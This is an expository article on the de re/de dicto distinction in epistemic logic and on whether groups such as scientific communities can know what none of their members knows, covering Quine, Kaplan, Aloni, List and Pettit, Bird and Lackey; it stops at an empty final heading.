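# Social knowing and the de re/de dicto distinction in groups and artificial agents

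## What is the difference between knowing something de re and knowing it de dicto?

In logic and the philosophy of language, the Latin terms *de re* ("about the thing") and *de dicto* ("about what is said") distinguish two ways a thought can be about an object. A thought is de re if it is about a particular thing, however anyone names or describes it, and de dicto if it is about whatever fits a name or description. The distinction applies to belief, hope, fear and desire as well as knowledge, and it is not limited to individual humans. According to the philosopher Alexander Bird, a community can know things that none of its members knows, which he calls *social knowing*. A member of a network can know something about another member without knowing who that is, and people now say that software knows things about its users. In each case, one can ask whether the knowledge is about a particular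 person or only about whoever fits a description. Philosophers disagree about what the answer depends on even when the knower is one human being.

### One sentence, two readings

The sentence "Mira knows that someone in her building has her spare key" can describe two different situations. Mira may remember leaving the key with a neighbour but not which one, or she may remember giving it to her neighbour Ines. If she locks herself out, she knows whose bell to ring only in the second situation. On the de dicto reading, Mira knows that there is a keyholder in the building, which is true in both situations. On the de re reading, there is a particular person whom Mira knows to have the key, which is true only if she remembers giving it to Ines.

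The American logician W. V. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, found the same two readings in sentences about hunting and wanting. A man who wants a sloop may want a particular boat, or he may want what Quine calls "mere relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop will do. Someone who wishes for a president may have a candidate in mind, or may simply prefer that form of government. Romance languages can mark the difference in the verb. In the Spanish for "I am looking for a dog that talks", the indicative *habla* is used for a particular dog and the subjunctive *hable* for any dog that talks.

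Knowing, believing, wanting and wishing are *propositional attitudes*, which are states that a person has towards something that can be true or false. Logicians make the two readings exact with *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things might be. Mira's information rules out many worlds, such as those in which she never had a spare key. She can't distinguish between the worlds it leaves open, so for all she knows, any of them could be the real one. The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka developed the logic of knowledge on this basis in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Its central symbol is the operator K. For an agent a and a sentence φ, K_a φ means "a knows that φ", and it is true exactly when φ is true in every world that a's information leaves open. Belief has a similar operator, but false beliefs can rule out the real world, whereas knowledge always leaves it open.

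Write P(x) for "x has the key", ∃x for "there is someone, x, such that", and m for Mira. The de dicto reading is

K_m ∃x P(x)

and the de re reading is

∃x K_m P(x).

A model with two worlds is enough to separate de re and de dicto knowledge. Suppose the building has two neighbours, Ines and Karl. In world 1 only Ines has the key, and in world 2 only Karl has it. Mira has forgotten whom she gave it to, so both worlds are possible as far as she knows.

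The de dicto formula is true if every world has a keyholder, even if the keyholder differs between worlds. Ines has the key in world 1 and Karl has it in world 2, so the formula is true. The de re formula is true only if the same person has the key in every world. It is false here because Ines has no key in world 2 and Karl has none in world 1. If Karl then truthfully says that he never had the key, world 2 is ruled out. Ines has the key in every remaining world, so both formulas are now true.

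The two formulas differ only in the order of K and ∃x. If K comes first, the keyholder may differ from world to world, but if ∃x comes first, the same person must hold the key in every world. So the de re formula implies the de dicto one (provided that the same people exist in all the worlds), but not the reverse.

In the model, "the keyholder" is a *non-rigid name* because it picks out Ines in world 1 and Karl in world 2. Before Karl speaks up, Mira trivially knows that the keyholder has the key, but there is no particular person whom she knows to have it. So a true report of what someone knows can include a name without implying that she knows something about a particular person.

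### Ralph and the man in the brown hat

Mira is merely ignorant. Quine's best-known example concerns somebody who is mistaken, and it is harder to deal with.

Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat in suspicious circumstances, and he believes this man is a spy. Ralph also vaguely knows a grey-haired man, a pillar of the community, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach. He does not think this man is a spy. The two are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt.

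In most sentences, one can swap two expressions for the same thing without changing whether the sentence is true. If the man in the brown hat is six feet tall, so is the man seen at the beach. This doesn't always work in belief reports. "Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy" is true, but replacing "the man in the brown hat" with "the man seen at the beach" makes it false, even though both phrases refer to the same man, Ortcutt. Quine calls such contexts *referentially opaque*. Possible worlds can explain why the swap fails. The truth of the report depends on the worlds compatible with Ralph's beliefs, and in those worlds the two descriptions pick out different men, one a spy and the other a respectable citizen.

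Proper names seem to behave in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* works through the standard example, in which Lois Lane believes that Superman is strong and that Clark Kent is not, because she does not know that they are the same man. The argument assumes that a competent speaker who sincerely accepts a sentence believes what it expresses, and that one who sincerely withholds assent does not. If Lois is also uninformed rather than irrational, it is very hard to allow "Clark Kent" to replace "Superman" in a report of her belief. A minority of philosophers, known as Naive Russellians, do allow it. They hold that a proper name contributes only its bearer to what a sentence expresses, so on their view Lois does believe that Clark Kent is strong, even though she would firmly deny it. This view keeps the semantics of names simple but contradicts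 what nearly everyone would say about Lois.

Quine drew a more drastic conclusion from the failure of substitution, that the formula ∃x(Ralph believes that x is a spy) is nonsense when taken at face value. For the formula to be true, some object must satisfy the condition "Ralph believes that x is a spy". Ortcutt satisfies it under one description but not under another, yet whether an object satisfies a condition is not supposed to depend on what anyone calls it. Quine was not ready to give up what the formula was meant to express, that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy, since believing that there are spies is plainly different from suspecting somebody.

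Quine's solution was to distinguish two belief relations. The first relates a believer to a proposition, as when Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy. The second is a three-place relation between a believer, a property and an object, as when Ralph believes spyhood *of* Ortcutt. In this second relation the object stands outside the opaque part, so any name or description that picks out Ortcutt will do. The result looks odd, because Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy and also believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy. Quine accepted both claims but denied that they make Ralph's beliefs contradictory. Ralph would contradict himself only if he believed of Ortcutt that he both is and is not a spy, and nothing in the story suggests that he does.

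### What it takes to have someone in mind

Quine thought that the step from the two-place belief relation to the three-place one was generally valid. On his view, if Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy, then Ralph believes of the man in the brown hat that he is a spy, and so there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy. The step from "a believes that n is F" to "there is someone of whom a believes that he or she is F" is called *exportation* because it moves the name n out of the belief clause.

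David Kaplan (1968), in *Quantifying In*, showed that unrestricted exportation ruins the distinction Quine wanted to protect. Suppose that Ralph, like most people, believes that there are spies but suspects nobody. He also believes that no two spies are exactly the same height, so he concludes that one spy is the shortest and that the shortest spy is a spy. If there really is exactly one shortest spy, exportation lets us infer that Ralph believes of that person that he or she is a spy, and hence that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy. That kind of fact was supposed to interest the FBI, but, as Kaplan observes, the FBI would not care about Ralph's opinions on the heights of spies.

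The argument also works with properties other than height. No two people are born at exactly the same place and time, so we can order all spies by place and time of birth and pick out the first. By exportation, anyone who believes that there are spies would then suspect someone in particular. The same thing happened with Mira's keyholder. Quine later gave up the rule of exportation because an argument by Hintikka, which Robert Sleigh also made, convinced him that he could not keep both the rule and the distinction.

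Kaplan's remedy was to let only some names out. A name n *represents* a person x to Ralph, in his sense, if it meets three conditions:

- n denotes x, that is, x is the one who fits it;
- n is a name *of* x for Ralph, which means that x played a significant part in the chain of events through which Ralph came to have the name;
- n is sufficiently vivid.

Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy if some name represents Ortcutt to Ralph and Ralph believes the sentence formed by putting that name before "is a spy".

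Kaplan explains the conditions through pictures. A photograph is of a particular person because of where it came from, not whom it resembles. A photograph of one twin also looks like the other, and a photograph may look nothing like the person it is of. If a monk copied a picture of Julius Caesar, and others copied the copy down the ages until no likeness remained, the last copy would still be a picture of Caesar. A police artist's portrait of Santa Claus, based on a careful reading of a poem, is a picture of nobody, even if some man in a costume looks just like it. Names work similarly. "The shortest spy" denotes a real person, but that person played no part in bringing the phrase to Ralph's mind, so it does not export. Kaplan can also name the first child born in the twenty-second century "Newman 1", but doing so does not enable him to have beliefs about that child.

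Kaplan requires vividness to handle a different sort of case. When Sherlock Holmes first examines a body, "the murderer" denotes the right person and has the right causal source, since the murderer left a mark on the body. But there is nobody yet whom Holmes believes to be the murderer. He has to collect evidence until the person takes on definite features in his mind. Vividness depends only on the thinker's own images, names and partial descriptions. It comes in degrees, and Kaplan concedes that the threshold depends partly on one's interests. He does not require the thinker to have met the person, or to be able to find him or recognise him on every occasion, so a scholar may be better acquainted with Caesar than with the man next door.

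Another merit of the account is that it distinguishes two readings of the claim that Ralph does not believe Ortcutt to be a spy. Suppose Ralph becomes less sure about the man at the beach, so that he neither believes nor disbelieves that this man is a spy, but he still believes that the man in the brown hat is one. The claim is true if it means that there is *some* name representing Ortcutt to Ralph under which Ralph does not believe him to be a spy, but false if it means that there is *no* such name under which he does. Quine's three-place relation leaves out the name, so it cannot separate the two readings.

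On the other hand, Kaplan's conditions are vaguer than they look in a list. How much causal contact is enough? How vivid is sufficiently vivid? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* raises a more theoretical worry. Kaplan wrote as a follower of Gottlob Frege, for whom thoughts reach objects only by way of concepts or modes of presentation, and a demand for real causal contact between mind and object fits badly with that picture. Kaplan did in fact abandon the Fregean view later. (His examples all concern people. Whether the names that a machine uses can have the right kind of source is a separate question.)

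*Latitudinarianism* holds that de re belief requires no special name and that any description will do, so long as something fits it. The term comes from Roderick Chisholm's *Knowledge and Belief* (1976), which states the position exactly. A property is an individual concept if something could have it but no two things could have it at the same time, as with being President of the United States. A person believes x to be F if x has a certain individual concept and the person accepts a proposition which entails that whatever has that concept is F. On this view, anyone in 1976 who accepted that the President was in Washington thereby believed of Gerald Ford that he was in Washington, even if they had never heard of Ford.

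There is something to be said for it. Chisholm takes an example from Ernest Sosa. A new soldier, Shorty, has joined a platoon, and the Lieutenant does not know this. The Lieutenant tells the Sergeant that the shortest man in the platoon should go first. Shorty is now the shortest man, and the Sergeant says to him: the Lieutenant thinks it best that you go first. Nobody would correct the Sergeant. Sosa concludes that the report is simply true. Chisholm imagines what Shorty could mutter in reply, namely that the Lieutenant cannot think any such thing about him, since the Lieutenant does not know that he exists. Chisholm sides with Shorty. The Sergeant's words were good enough for practical purposes, but strictly he should have said that what the Lieutenant believes *implies* that it would be best for Shorty to go first. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Chisholm's paper among the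 defences of latitudinarianism. In the paper he calls the simple version overly permissive and proposes to add a condition about what the believer knows.)

Sosa's case is good evidence about how people talk, but it seems weaker evidence about the Lieutenant's state of mind. Another pair of cases suggests that the latitudinarian misses a real difference between states of mind. Sally works out on general grounds that exactly one person is at Disneyland and that anyone at Disneyland is happy. Brenda watches the only visitor, Bill, from her hotel window and sees his delight. Both believe that the person at Disneyland is happy. If Bill left and a miserable man took his place, Brenda could still keep her belief about the man she had watched, but Sally would have no such belief to keep. A latitudinarian can reply that Brenda merely has more descriptions of Bill than Sally does. Chisholm himself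 remarks that when we look into our own minds, we find no obvious line between de re and de dicto beliefs like the one between beliefs and desires.

Tyler Burge thinks that the difference lies in the content of the thought. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* describes two accounts that he gave in 1977. On the semantic account, to report a de re belief is to relate the believer to an object through an open sentence, such as "that is red". The word "that" has no fixed meaning that determines its object, so what it refers to depends on how it is applied in context. On the epistemic account, a belief is de re if it is not completely conceptualised. "The shortest spy in all the world in 2019" is completely conceptual, because anyone who understands the words has the whole thought, wherever they are. "That red sphere" is not completely conceptual, because what it is about depends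 on which sphere is in front of the thinker.

Chisholm and the early Kaplan tried to build de re belief out of de dicto belief by adding conditions. Burge reversed this order, arguing that anyone who has de dicto beliefs must also have de re ones, while a creature could have de re beliefs without any de dicto ones. If that is right, thinking about a particular thing in view is more basic than thinking about whatever fits a description. The two approaches agree about the shortest spy but disagree about whether one can explain contact with an object by starting from thoughts that lack it. Burge's account seems strongest where perception is involved. It has more difficulty with thoughts about Caesar, because a scholar today cannot point to him and must rely on a long chain of other people's words. Kaplan's causal condition helps with such cases.

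### Knowing who someone is

Hintikka approached the matter through a more homely notion, that of knowing who somebody is. In his logic, a knows who b is exactly when

∃x K_a(x = b).

In words, the same person is b in every world that a's information leaves open. Before Karl speaks up, Mira does not know who the keyholder is, because the keyholder is Ines in one of her worlds and Karl in the other. Afterwards she does. The formula also gives a rule for exportation. From "a knows that b is F" we can infer "there is someone whom a knows to be F", provided that a knows who b is. Ralph does not know who the shortest spy is, so the rule does not let us infer that there is someone he knows to be a spy.

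What counts as knowing who somebody is seems to vary. Hintikka admitted in his book that the criteria are "highly variable", and Maria Aloni's *Knowing-who in quantified epistemic logic* builds this variation into the logic. In her example, two cards lie face down in front of you, the Ace of Hearts and the Ace of Spades, and you do not know which is which. You win ten dollars if you pick the Ace of Hearts and lose ten if you pick the Ace of Spades. Do you know which card is the winning card? You do if somebody is asking about the rules, since you can answer that it is the Ace of Hearts. But you can't help somebody who wants to place a bet, because you don't know whether the winning card is on the left or the right. Both answers are correct, because the first person identifies cards by suit and the second by position, which changes what the question means.

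The same happens with people. A receptionist at a clinic may know that patient 4471 has the penicillin allergy without knowing which face in the waiting room is that patient's. She knows who has the allergy if we identify people by number, but not if we identify them by face, or by name when the file has only numbers.

Aloni calls a way of identifying things a *conceptual cover*. An individual concept, in her logic, is a function that assigns to each possible world one individual: "the card on the left" assigns to each world whichever card lies on the left there. A conceptual cover is a set of such concepts that meets one requirement. In every world, each individual is the value of exactly one concept in the set. In symbols, with W for the set of worlds, D for the set of individuals and C for the cover,

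for every w in W and every d in D, there is exactly one c in C with c(w) = d.

So {the card on the left, the card on the right} is a cover, and {the Ace of Hearts, the Ace of Spades} is another. The mixed set {the card on the left, the Ace of Spades} is not a cover, because if the card on the left is the Ace of Spades, both descriptions refer to that card and neither refers to the other.

Quantifiers range over the concepts in a cover, and context selects the cover. In the card game, there are two possible worlds, one with the Ace of Hearts on the left and one with it on the right. "You know which card is the winning card" is true under the cover of suits, because the concept "the Ace of Hearts" picks out the winning card in both worlds. It is false under the cover of positions, because neither "the card on the left" nor "the card on the right" picks out the winning card in both. Under a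 third cover, {the winning card, the losing card}, the sentence is trivially true, because you need only know that the winning card is the winning card.

This resolves Ralph's case. Hintikka's original logic had trouble with it because that logic tracks single individuals across worlds, and in Ralph's worlds two men have a claim to be Ortcutt. "The man in the brown hat" and "the man seen at the beach" cannot belong to the same cover, since they would count Ortcutt twice in the real world. "Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy" is true under a cover that contains the first concept, and "Ralph believes Ortcutt not to be a spy" is true under a cover that contains the second. Aloni therefore answers Quine's question of whether Ralph believes this man to be a spy by saying that it depends on the cover. She suggests that the story remains puzzling because it draws the reader's attention to both ways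 of identifying Ortcutt, and the reader must choose one to understand the question. Her change to the logic is otherwise small. She proves that as long as everybody sticks to one cover, exactly the same inferences are valid as in ordinary quantified logic of knowledge. Other logics make further distinctions, with different operators for knowing something about a name and knowing it about the bearer.

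A milder version of the shortest spy problem arises here. The definition of a cover allows one that contains "the shortest spy", and under such a cover, "there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy" is true. Aloni does not deny this, but she holds that ordinary conversation rules out such a cover, because a speaker who meant so little by the sentence would break Paul Grice's norm that one should be as informative as the exchange requires. This explains well why the sentence *sounds* false, but it would hardly satisfy Burge or the Kaplan of 1968. For them, Ralph lacks a connection to a particular person, regardless of what the people who talk about him find informative.

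### One pair of terms, three uses

Some of this disagreement is about words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three things that philosophers have meant by the Latin terms.

The first is the order of quantifier and operator. A report is de re in this sense if an expression outside the scope of the attitude verb, such as "someone", governs a pronoun or variable inside it. ∃x K_m P(x) is therefore de re and K_m ∃x P(x) is de dicto, which one can tell from the order of the symbols.

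People also use the terms to distinguish reports by whether names can be swapped. In this sense, a report is de re if it stays true whichever name is used for the object. This test often agrees with the one based on the order of the symbols, but not always. "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" is de dicto by the order test because the name is inside the belief clause. Fregeans also count it as de dicto by the swapping test, because they don't allow "Superman" to replace "Clark Kent". Naive Russellians allow the swap, so they count the same sentence as de re by that test.

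Finally, the distinction can concern the thinker's link to the object. In this sense, a report is de re only if it ascribes a property to the object itself. For example, it might ascribe to Bill the property of being believed by Brenda to be happy. It is hard to see how Bill could have that property unless Brenda stands in some actual cognitive relation to him.

The quarrel over Shorty looks different once these are apart. "Shorty is such that the Lieutenant thinks he should go first" has the de re order, and it allows any other name for Shorty. Sosa and Chisholm can agree on both points. What they disagree about is whether the sentence is true of a Lieutenant who has no link to Shorty, and no amount of care with the order of symbols will decide that. The same caution applies to formal models in general. Somebody who writes ∃x K_a P(x) has stated that a's knowledge is about a particular thing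 and has not yet explained what about a makes it so. (To complicate matters, *De Dicto versus De Facto Attitudes*, a paper on the logic of attitude reports, reserves "de dicto" for knowledge that involves a linguistic understanding of the parts of the sentence known. Most authors ask for nothing so demanding.)

Neither category captures *de se* belief, which is about oneself and held as being about oneself. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket in search of the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had already believed of a particular person, who was in fact Perry, that this person was making a mess, but that belief did not make him look into his own trolley. Quine's notation doesn't capture the change in what Perry believed. Quine renders "someone believes he is Napoleon"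 as "there is someone who believes, of that very person, that he is Napoleon". This would also be true of a man who sees his own reflection, mistakes it for a stranger, and believes the stranger is Napoleon. David Lewis, in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), concluded that the object of a *de se* belief is a property that the believer ascribes to himself, rather than a proposition, which is true or false of a whole world. A person could know every fact about which world is the real one and still not know which of its inhabitants he is. Not everybody thinks that first-person thought needs its own category; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2014) and Ofra Magidor (2015) among the sceptics.

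## Can a group know what none of its members knows?

People say that groups know things as readily as they say it of Mira or Ralph. A company knew that its brakes were faulty, the police know where the suspect is hiding, science knows how old the Earth is. Often the speaker means only that some suitable person in the group knows. The dispute is about cases in which there is no such person. Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, take one from Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation on the US Navy ship *Palau*. Each member of the team that tracks the ship's position supplies one piece of information. As Hiller and Randall describe it, none of them knows where the ship is, yet the ship steers successfully, so it is natural to say that the crew knows. (One might object that whoever puts the pieces together surely learns the position. Some of the invented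 cases in this literature try to close that gap.)

### Who has the belief when a group has one?

Philosophers who disagree about group belief sometimes mean different things by it. Christian List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, distinguishes three kinds. An *aggregate* attitude is a summary of what the members think, such as a majority view or an average. A pollster can compute one for everyone born in 1990, though most of them have never met. A *common* attitude is one that every member holds, believes the others hold, and so on; common knowledge is the best-known example. Common attitudes help people coordinate. For example, a banknote keeps its value because people believe others will accept it. A *corporate* attitude belongs to an organised group that acts as an agent, and guides what the group does.

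The *summative account* treats every attitude of a group as a summary of its members' attitudes. Anthony Quinton, its usual representative, wrote in 1975 that to ascribe a mental state to a group is "always an indirect way of ascribing such predicates to its members". On this account, to say that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law against trade unions is just to say that all or most industrial workers are determined to resist it.

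The view that a group knows something when most of its members know it is too crude even for its supporters. Jesper Kallestrup (2022), in *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited*, refines it in three steps before arguing against it. First, a government can know something because a few cabinet ministers know it, so he replaces "most members" with a significant number of *operative* members, the ones with authority to decide. Second, these members must also know that the others know. Otherwise each might be keeping the matter secret, and none would have good reason to act on it for the group. Third, they must know it in their capacity as members. Kallestrup imagines a university Library Committee and a Squash Club that happen to consist of the same seven students. The committee knows that the library is short of textbooks. Without the third condition, the Squash Club would know this too, although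 it has no bearing on what the club does.

On Margaret Gilbert's account, a group believes something when its members jointly commit themselves to believing it as a body, thereby forming what she calls a *plural subject*. An appointments committee can believe that one applicant is the best qualified, even though she was nobody's first choice, as long as every member has shown that they are willing to let this stand as the committee's view. Gilbert's account is *non-summative* because it allows a group to believe something that none of its members believes.

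However, people can choose what to commit themselves to, but not what their evidence supports. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates this with a tobacco company. Every member knows of the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and each privately thinks that it gives the company reason to print warnings on the packets. But because so much money is at stake, none of them would accept this as the company's view. If the company's evidence includes only what its members jointly accept, it has no reason to print warnings. It might even be justified in believing that smoking is harmless, based on a few small studies in which nobody happened to fall ill. The essay rightly calls this absurd. The example is a weaker objection to joint commitment as an account of group *belief*, because a company can perhaps form a belief by agreement, even though it can't come to know something that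 way.

List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), ask how a group is organised to act. They define an agent as a system with beliefs about its environment, goals, and a capacity to pursue those goals in line with its beliefs. A belief is any state of the system whose function is to represent the environment. The definition does not require a brain or consciousness, so a court, a company or a state can meet it if its procedures produce reasonably coherent action. The members need not share the group's beliefs. Through its intelligence services, a state can act on beliefs that most of its citizens have never considered.

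Alexander Bird thinks group knowledge requires less organisation than this. The scientific community has no board and does not vote on its results, but he thinks it knows a great deal, including things no living scientist knows.

The opposite extreme is the view that groups have no beliefs at all. Quinton himself called talk of group beliefs "plainly metaphorical", although he thought that the metaphor could be translated into claims about members. One argument for the view is that only something with a mind can believe anything, and groups have no minds. Raul Hakli and K. Brad Wray avoid the problem by proposing that groups can know without believing, because they *accept* things, which means that they commit themselves to acting as if those things were true. Philip Kitcher, and Ronald Giere with Barton Moffatt, hold that it is always inappropriate to ascribe knowledge to a group. Kallestrup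 replies that people do so constantly and without any trouble. This reply is weak, since people also say that markets are nervous. List's definition of belief supports a better one. If a belief is whatever state does a certain job, then whether a company has beliefs depends on how it works, and its lack of a brain does not rule them out. A philosopher who thinks that belief requires consciousness will reject the definition, but that is a disagreement about belief in general rather than about groups.

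Some of these positions are compatible, because a group's aggregate and corporate attitudes can differ. A survey may find that most of a company's staff think a product is unsafe while the company's own plans treat it as safe, and reports of both attitudes are then true. So one can accept both a summative account of electorates and List and Pettit's account of courts and companies. Quinton is their rival only because he meant his account to cover every group. Gilbert is also a rival. List places her plural subjects closer to corporate attitudes than to common ones, but he doubts that we need a new subject every time people do something together. Bird's view is harder to place, because he treats science as a knower in its own right, whereas List uses climate scientists' belief in human-induced climate change as an example of an aggregate attitude.

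### Three voters and two premises

A simple example suggests that an organised group cannot just adopt the opinions of its majority. Suppose a board of three must decide whether to close a bridge, and its rules require closure if the traffic is too heavy for the design and the steel has corroded. The members think as follows.

| | p: the traffic is too heavy | q: the steel has corroded | p and q: both are true |
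|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's views are consistent, but the majority views are not, because most members accept p, most accept q, and most reject "p and q". Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. If the board votes on the conclusion, it keeps the bridge open while accepting both reasons for closing it. If it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, it closes the bridge against the opinion of two of its three members.

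List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Apart from special cases, no rule for combining opinions can guarantee a consistent and complete set of group beliefs while making the group's belief about each proposition depend only on what the members think about that proposition. To stay consistent, a group must sometimes overrule its members on one question because of what they think about others. In the table, at least one member accepts the conclusion, but a group can also believe a conclusion that every member rejects. Suppose there are three premises and each of three members rejects a different one. Each premise still wins by two votes to one, so a board that reasons from its premises will believe the conclusion even though all its members reject it.

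This is strong evidence that an organised group can *believe* what no member believes, but it does not show the same for knowledge. Nobody can know a falsehood, so if member 1 knows that the steel has corroded, member 2 cannot know that it has not. If we read "yes" in the table as "knows" and "no" as "does not know", the contradiction disappears. Most members then know p and most know q, but only one knows both. So most members can know each premise without most of them knowing the conclusion, which is awkward for a summative account with a majority rule. But this does not give the board any knowledge that none of its members has.

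The board would also need to reach its conclusion in a sufficiently reliable way, which the dilemma does not address. In the version with three premises, suppose that each member judges each premise correctly four times out of five, independently of the others, and that each premise was as likely to be true as false beforehand. A premise accepted by two votes to one then has an 80% chance of being true. If the premises are independent of each other, the chance that all three are true is about 51%. The board's conclusion may well be true, but hardly anyone would say that the board knows it. Better-informed members or a larger board could change that.

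An argument in The Philosophers' Magazine against summative accounts needs the same caution. Ninety-nine prison guards know that only Alan, Bart or Chris could be planning an escape. A third of them have good reason to believe that it is Alan alone, another third Bart alone, and the rest Chris alone. All 99 justifiedly believe that somebody is planning an escape, but for each prisoner, 66 guards justifiedly believe that he is not the one. By majority rule, the group is justified in believing both that someone is planning an escape and that nobody is. This is a serious problem for a summative account of justified belief, but a summative account of group knowledge escapes it. If Alan is the one planning an escape, at most 33 guards *know* that someone is, which is too few for a majority. The other 66 inferred it from a false premise, and most philosophers deny that one can gain knowledge in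 that way.

### Dr N. and the forgotten article

Bird's own argument for social knowing does not use voting at all. Mark Povich, in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, sets out the account in the form that its critics usually discuss. A community S has social knowledge of a proposition p if and only if it meets five conditions:

- p is true;
- the relevant members of S, such as other scientists, can get hold of this information, whether or not the public can;
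- S has characteristic outputs that are propositional, which means that they can be true or false;
- S has characteristic mechanisms whose function is to ensure that these outputs are true, or to make this more likely;
- the outputs are inputs for social actions or for social cognitive structures, which may include the structure that produced them.

The last three conditions are Bird's (2010). Jennifer Lackey combined them with truth and accessibility into a set of necessary and sufficient conditions, and Povich endorses her version, although Bird never claimed to give such a set. In science, the outputs are mainly journal articles, peer review is one of the mechanisms, and other researchers and engineers use the results. There must also be a community that does the knowing. In *When is There a Group that Knows?* (2014), Bird draws on Émile Durkheim's sociology to explain when a collection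 of people is more than the sum of its members. He argues, roughly, that scientists form such a whole because they divide the intellectual work and so depend on one another.

Dr N. makes a discovery in a field that attracts little interest, and the *Journal of X-ology* publishes it after peer review. A few years later Dr N. is dead, and the editor, the referees and the few readers have died or forgotten the paper. Later, Professor O. needs results from this field, searches the indexes and finds the article. She cites it in her own widely read work, and many scientists learn the result. Bird thinks science knew the result even in the years between, because the article was in the library throughout and any scientist who needed the result could have found it.

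Bird contrasts this with Dr Q., a recluse who also makes a discovery but dies without telling anyone. She knew something that science did not. Once both scientists are dead, nobody alive has either result in mind, but on his view science knows Dr N.'s result and not Dr Q.'s, because only Dr N.'s was published. Philosophers express this by saying that social knowledge does not *supervene* on the minds of the members, which means that two communities could be exactly alike in what goes on in every member's head and still differ in what they know.

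The story of the emperor's new clothes is the converse case. Everybody can see that the emperor is naked but keeps quiet, supposing that the others see beautiful clothes. On Quinton's account the crowd believes that he is naked, since all its members do. List points out that this aggregate attitude differs from the common attitude that the members falsely attribute to each other. Gilbert describes similar *secrecy situations*, in which each member believes something but fears the others' mockery. It sounds wrong to say that such a group believes it, or knows it. Bird's conditions would explain why, since the crowd has no public output about the emperor's clothes and so nothing to act on together. When somebody speaks up, nobody learns anything new about the emperor, but their beliefs about one another's beliefs may collapse. List mentions a survey suggesting that in 1968 most white American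 adults greatly overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation.

### Lackey's objections

Lackey (2014) doubts that the scientific community knows Dr N.'s result, d, during the years when everyone has forgotten it. Her first objection assumes that if someone knows that p, it is epistemically rational for them to act as if p. It also assumes that a group does something only if at least one of its members causally contributes to it. Suppose the community approves a drug whose safety depends on d. It can only do so through people who have never heard of d, and if they turn out to be right, they are merely lucky. So it is not rational for the community to act as if d, and therefore it does not know d.

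Povich replies that "act as if" can mean either acting in accordance with knowledge or acting *on* it. Somebody who knows that her train is cancelled, but stays at home because she has a cold, acts only in accordance with her knowledge. Povich thinks that knowledge makes an action rational only when the agent acts on it. For the community to act on d, Dr N.'s article must help to bring about the decision, and in Lackey's story it does not. Povich then describes a case in which it does. An automated system that the community trusts checks old papers for properties such as statistical power and effect size, finds Dr N.'s result and passes it to a second trusted system, which recommends developing a drug. Somebody clicks "approve" without being aware of d.

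This shows that a community could act on something that none of its members has in mind. It is less clear that this helps with the case of Dr N. Bird's story has no such systems, so the article can influence a decision only if somebody reads it, and then somebody knows d. Povich can answer that knowledge does not have to be in use to be knowledge. But then the claim that the community knows d depends entirely on the article's capacity to guide action, and Lackey disputes that an unread article gives a *community* that capacity.

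In another of Lackey's examples, adapted from Deborah Tollefsen, the 47 members of a United Nations population commission work separately and enter their data into a computer. The computer calculates that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising and automatically sends this result to the *New York Times*, which reports it as the commission's finding. No member is aware of the finding. Lackey doubts that the commission has acted at all, any more than a lift acts when its doors open. If the members then voted on whether to fund programmes for Latinos, the computer's output would not affect their decision. Hiller and Randall reply that even a person's knowledge guides action only in suitable circumstances. Someone who has no time to think may answer a question wrongly even though she knows the answer. The commission could resolve in advance to vote for the money if the birth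 rate turns out to be rising, and leave an intern to press the button. Its knowledge would then guide its vote, although nobody in the room would know that the rate was rising.

The second objection concerns *defeaters*, considerations that take away the justification for a belief. Suppose most scientists come to believe that d is false, say so in lectures, and approve drugs on that assumption. Lackey argues that the community now believes not-d, and that this belief defeats its supposed knowledge of d. If so, social knowledge may be much rarer than Bird would like, since for many scientific claims there are scientists who believe the opposite. Group beliefs would also be able to defeat other group beliefs but not to justify them, which would be an arbitrary asymmetry.

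Povich argues that the knowledge defeats the false belief, not the other way round. He borrows an idea from Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief can lose its justification if the believer had another reliable method available and would have believed something else by using it. Looking up past results is such a method, a kind of "social introspection", and it would have turned up Dr N.'s article, so the belief in not-d loses its justification. If other publications give misleading support to not-d, Povich allows that the two may cancel each other out. Social knowledge would then be rarer, but he suspects that any plausible account must accept this, given how much scientists disagree.

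He also offers a way to do without defeaters. Some philosophers hold that one must not believe what one does not know. A community that believes not-d violates this norm, which explains why something has gone wrong even if the community still knows d. The drawback is that the community then knows something and believes the opposite at the same time. This is easier to imagine of a large community with a library than of one person, but it makes social knowing seem less like the knowing we are used to.

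Finally, Lackey distinguishes between knowing something and being in a position to know it. If there is an unopened letter on my desk in which a friend confesses to a crime, I can find out what he did by opening it, but I do not yet know. She thinks the scientific community is in the same position with Dr N.'s article. Povich replies that this comparison begs the question, because it assumes that the article is not yet part of what the community knows. He instead compares the article to a memory that one is not currently thinking about. In his view, individual scientists are only in a position to know d, but the community already knows it. Both comparisons fit the story, so to choose between them we need an independent account of what storing knowledge involves, and Bird's later defenders and critics disagree about this.

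### Access and organisation

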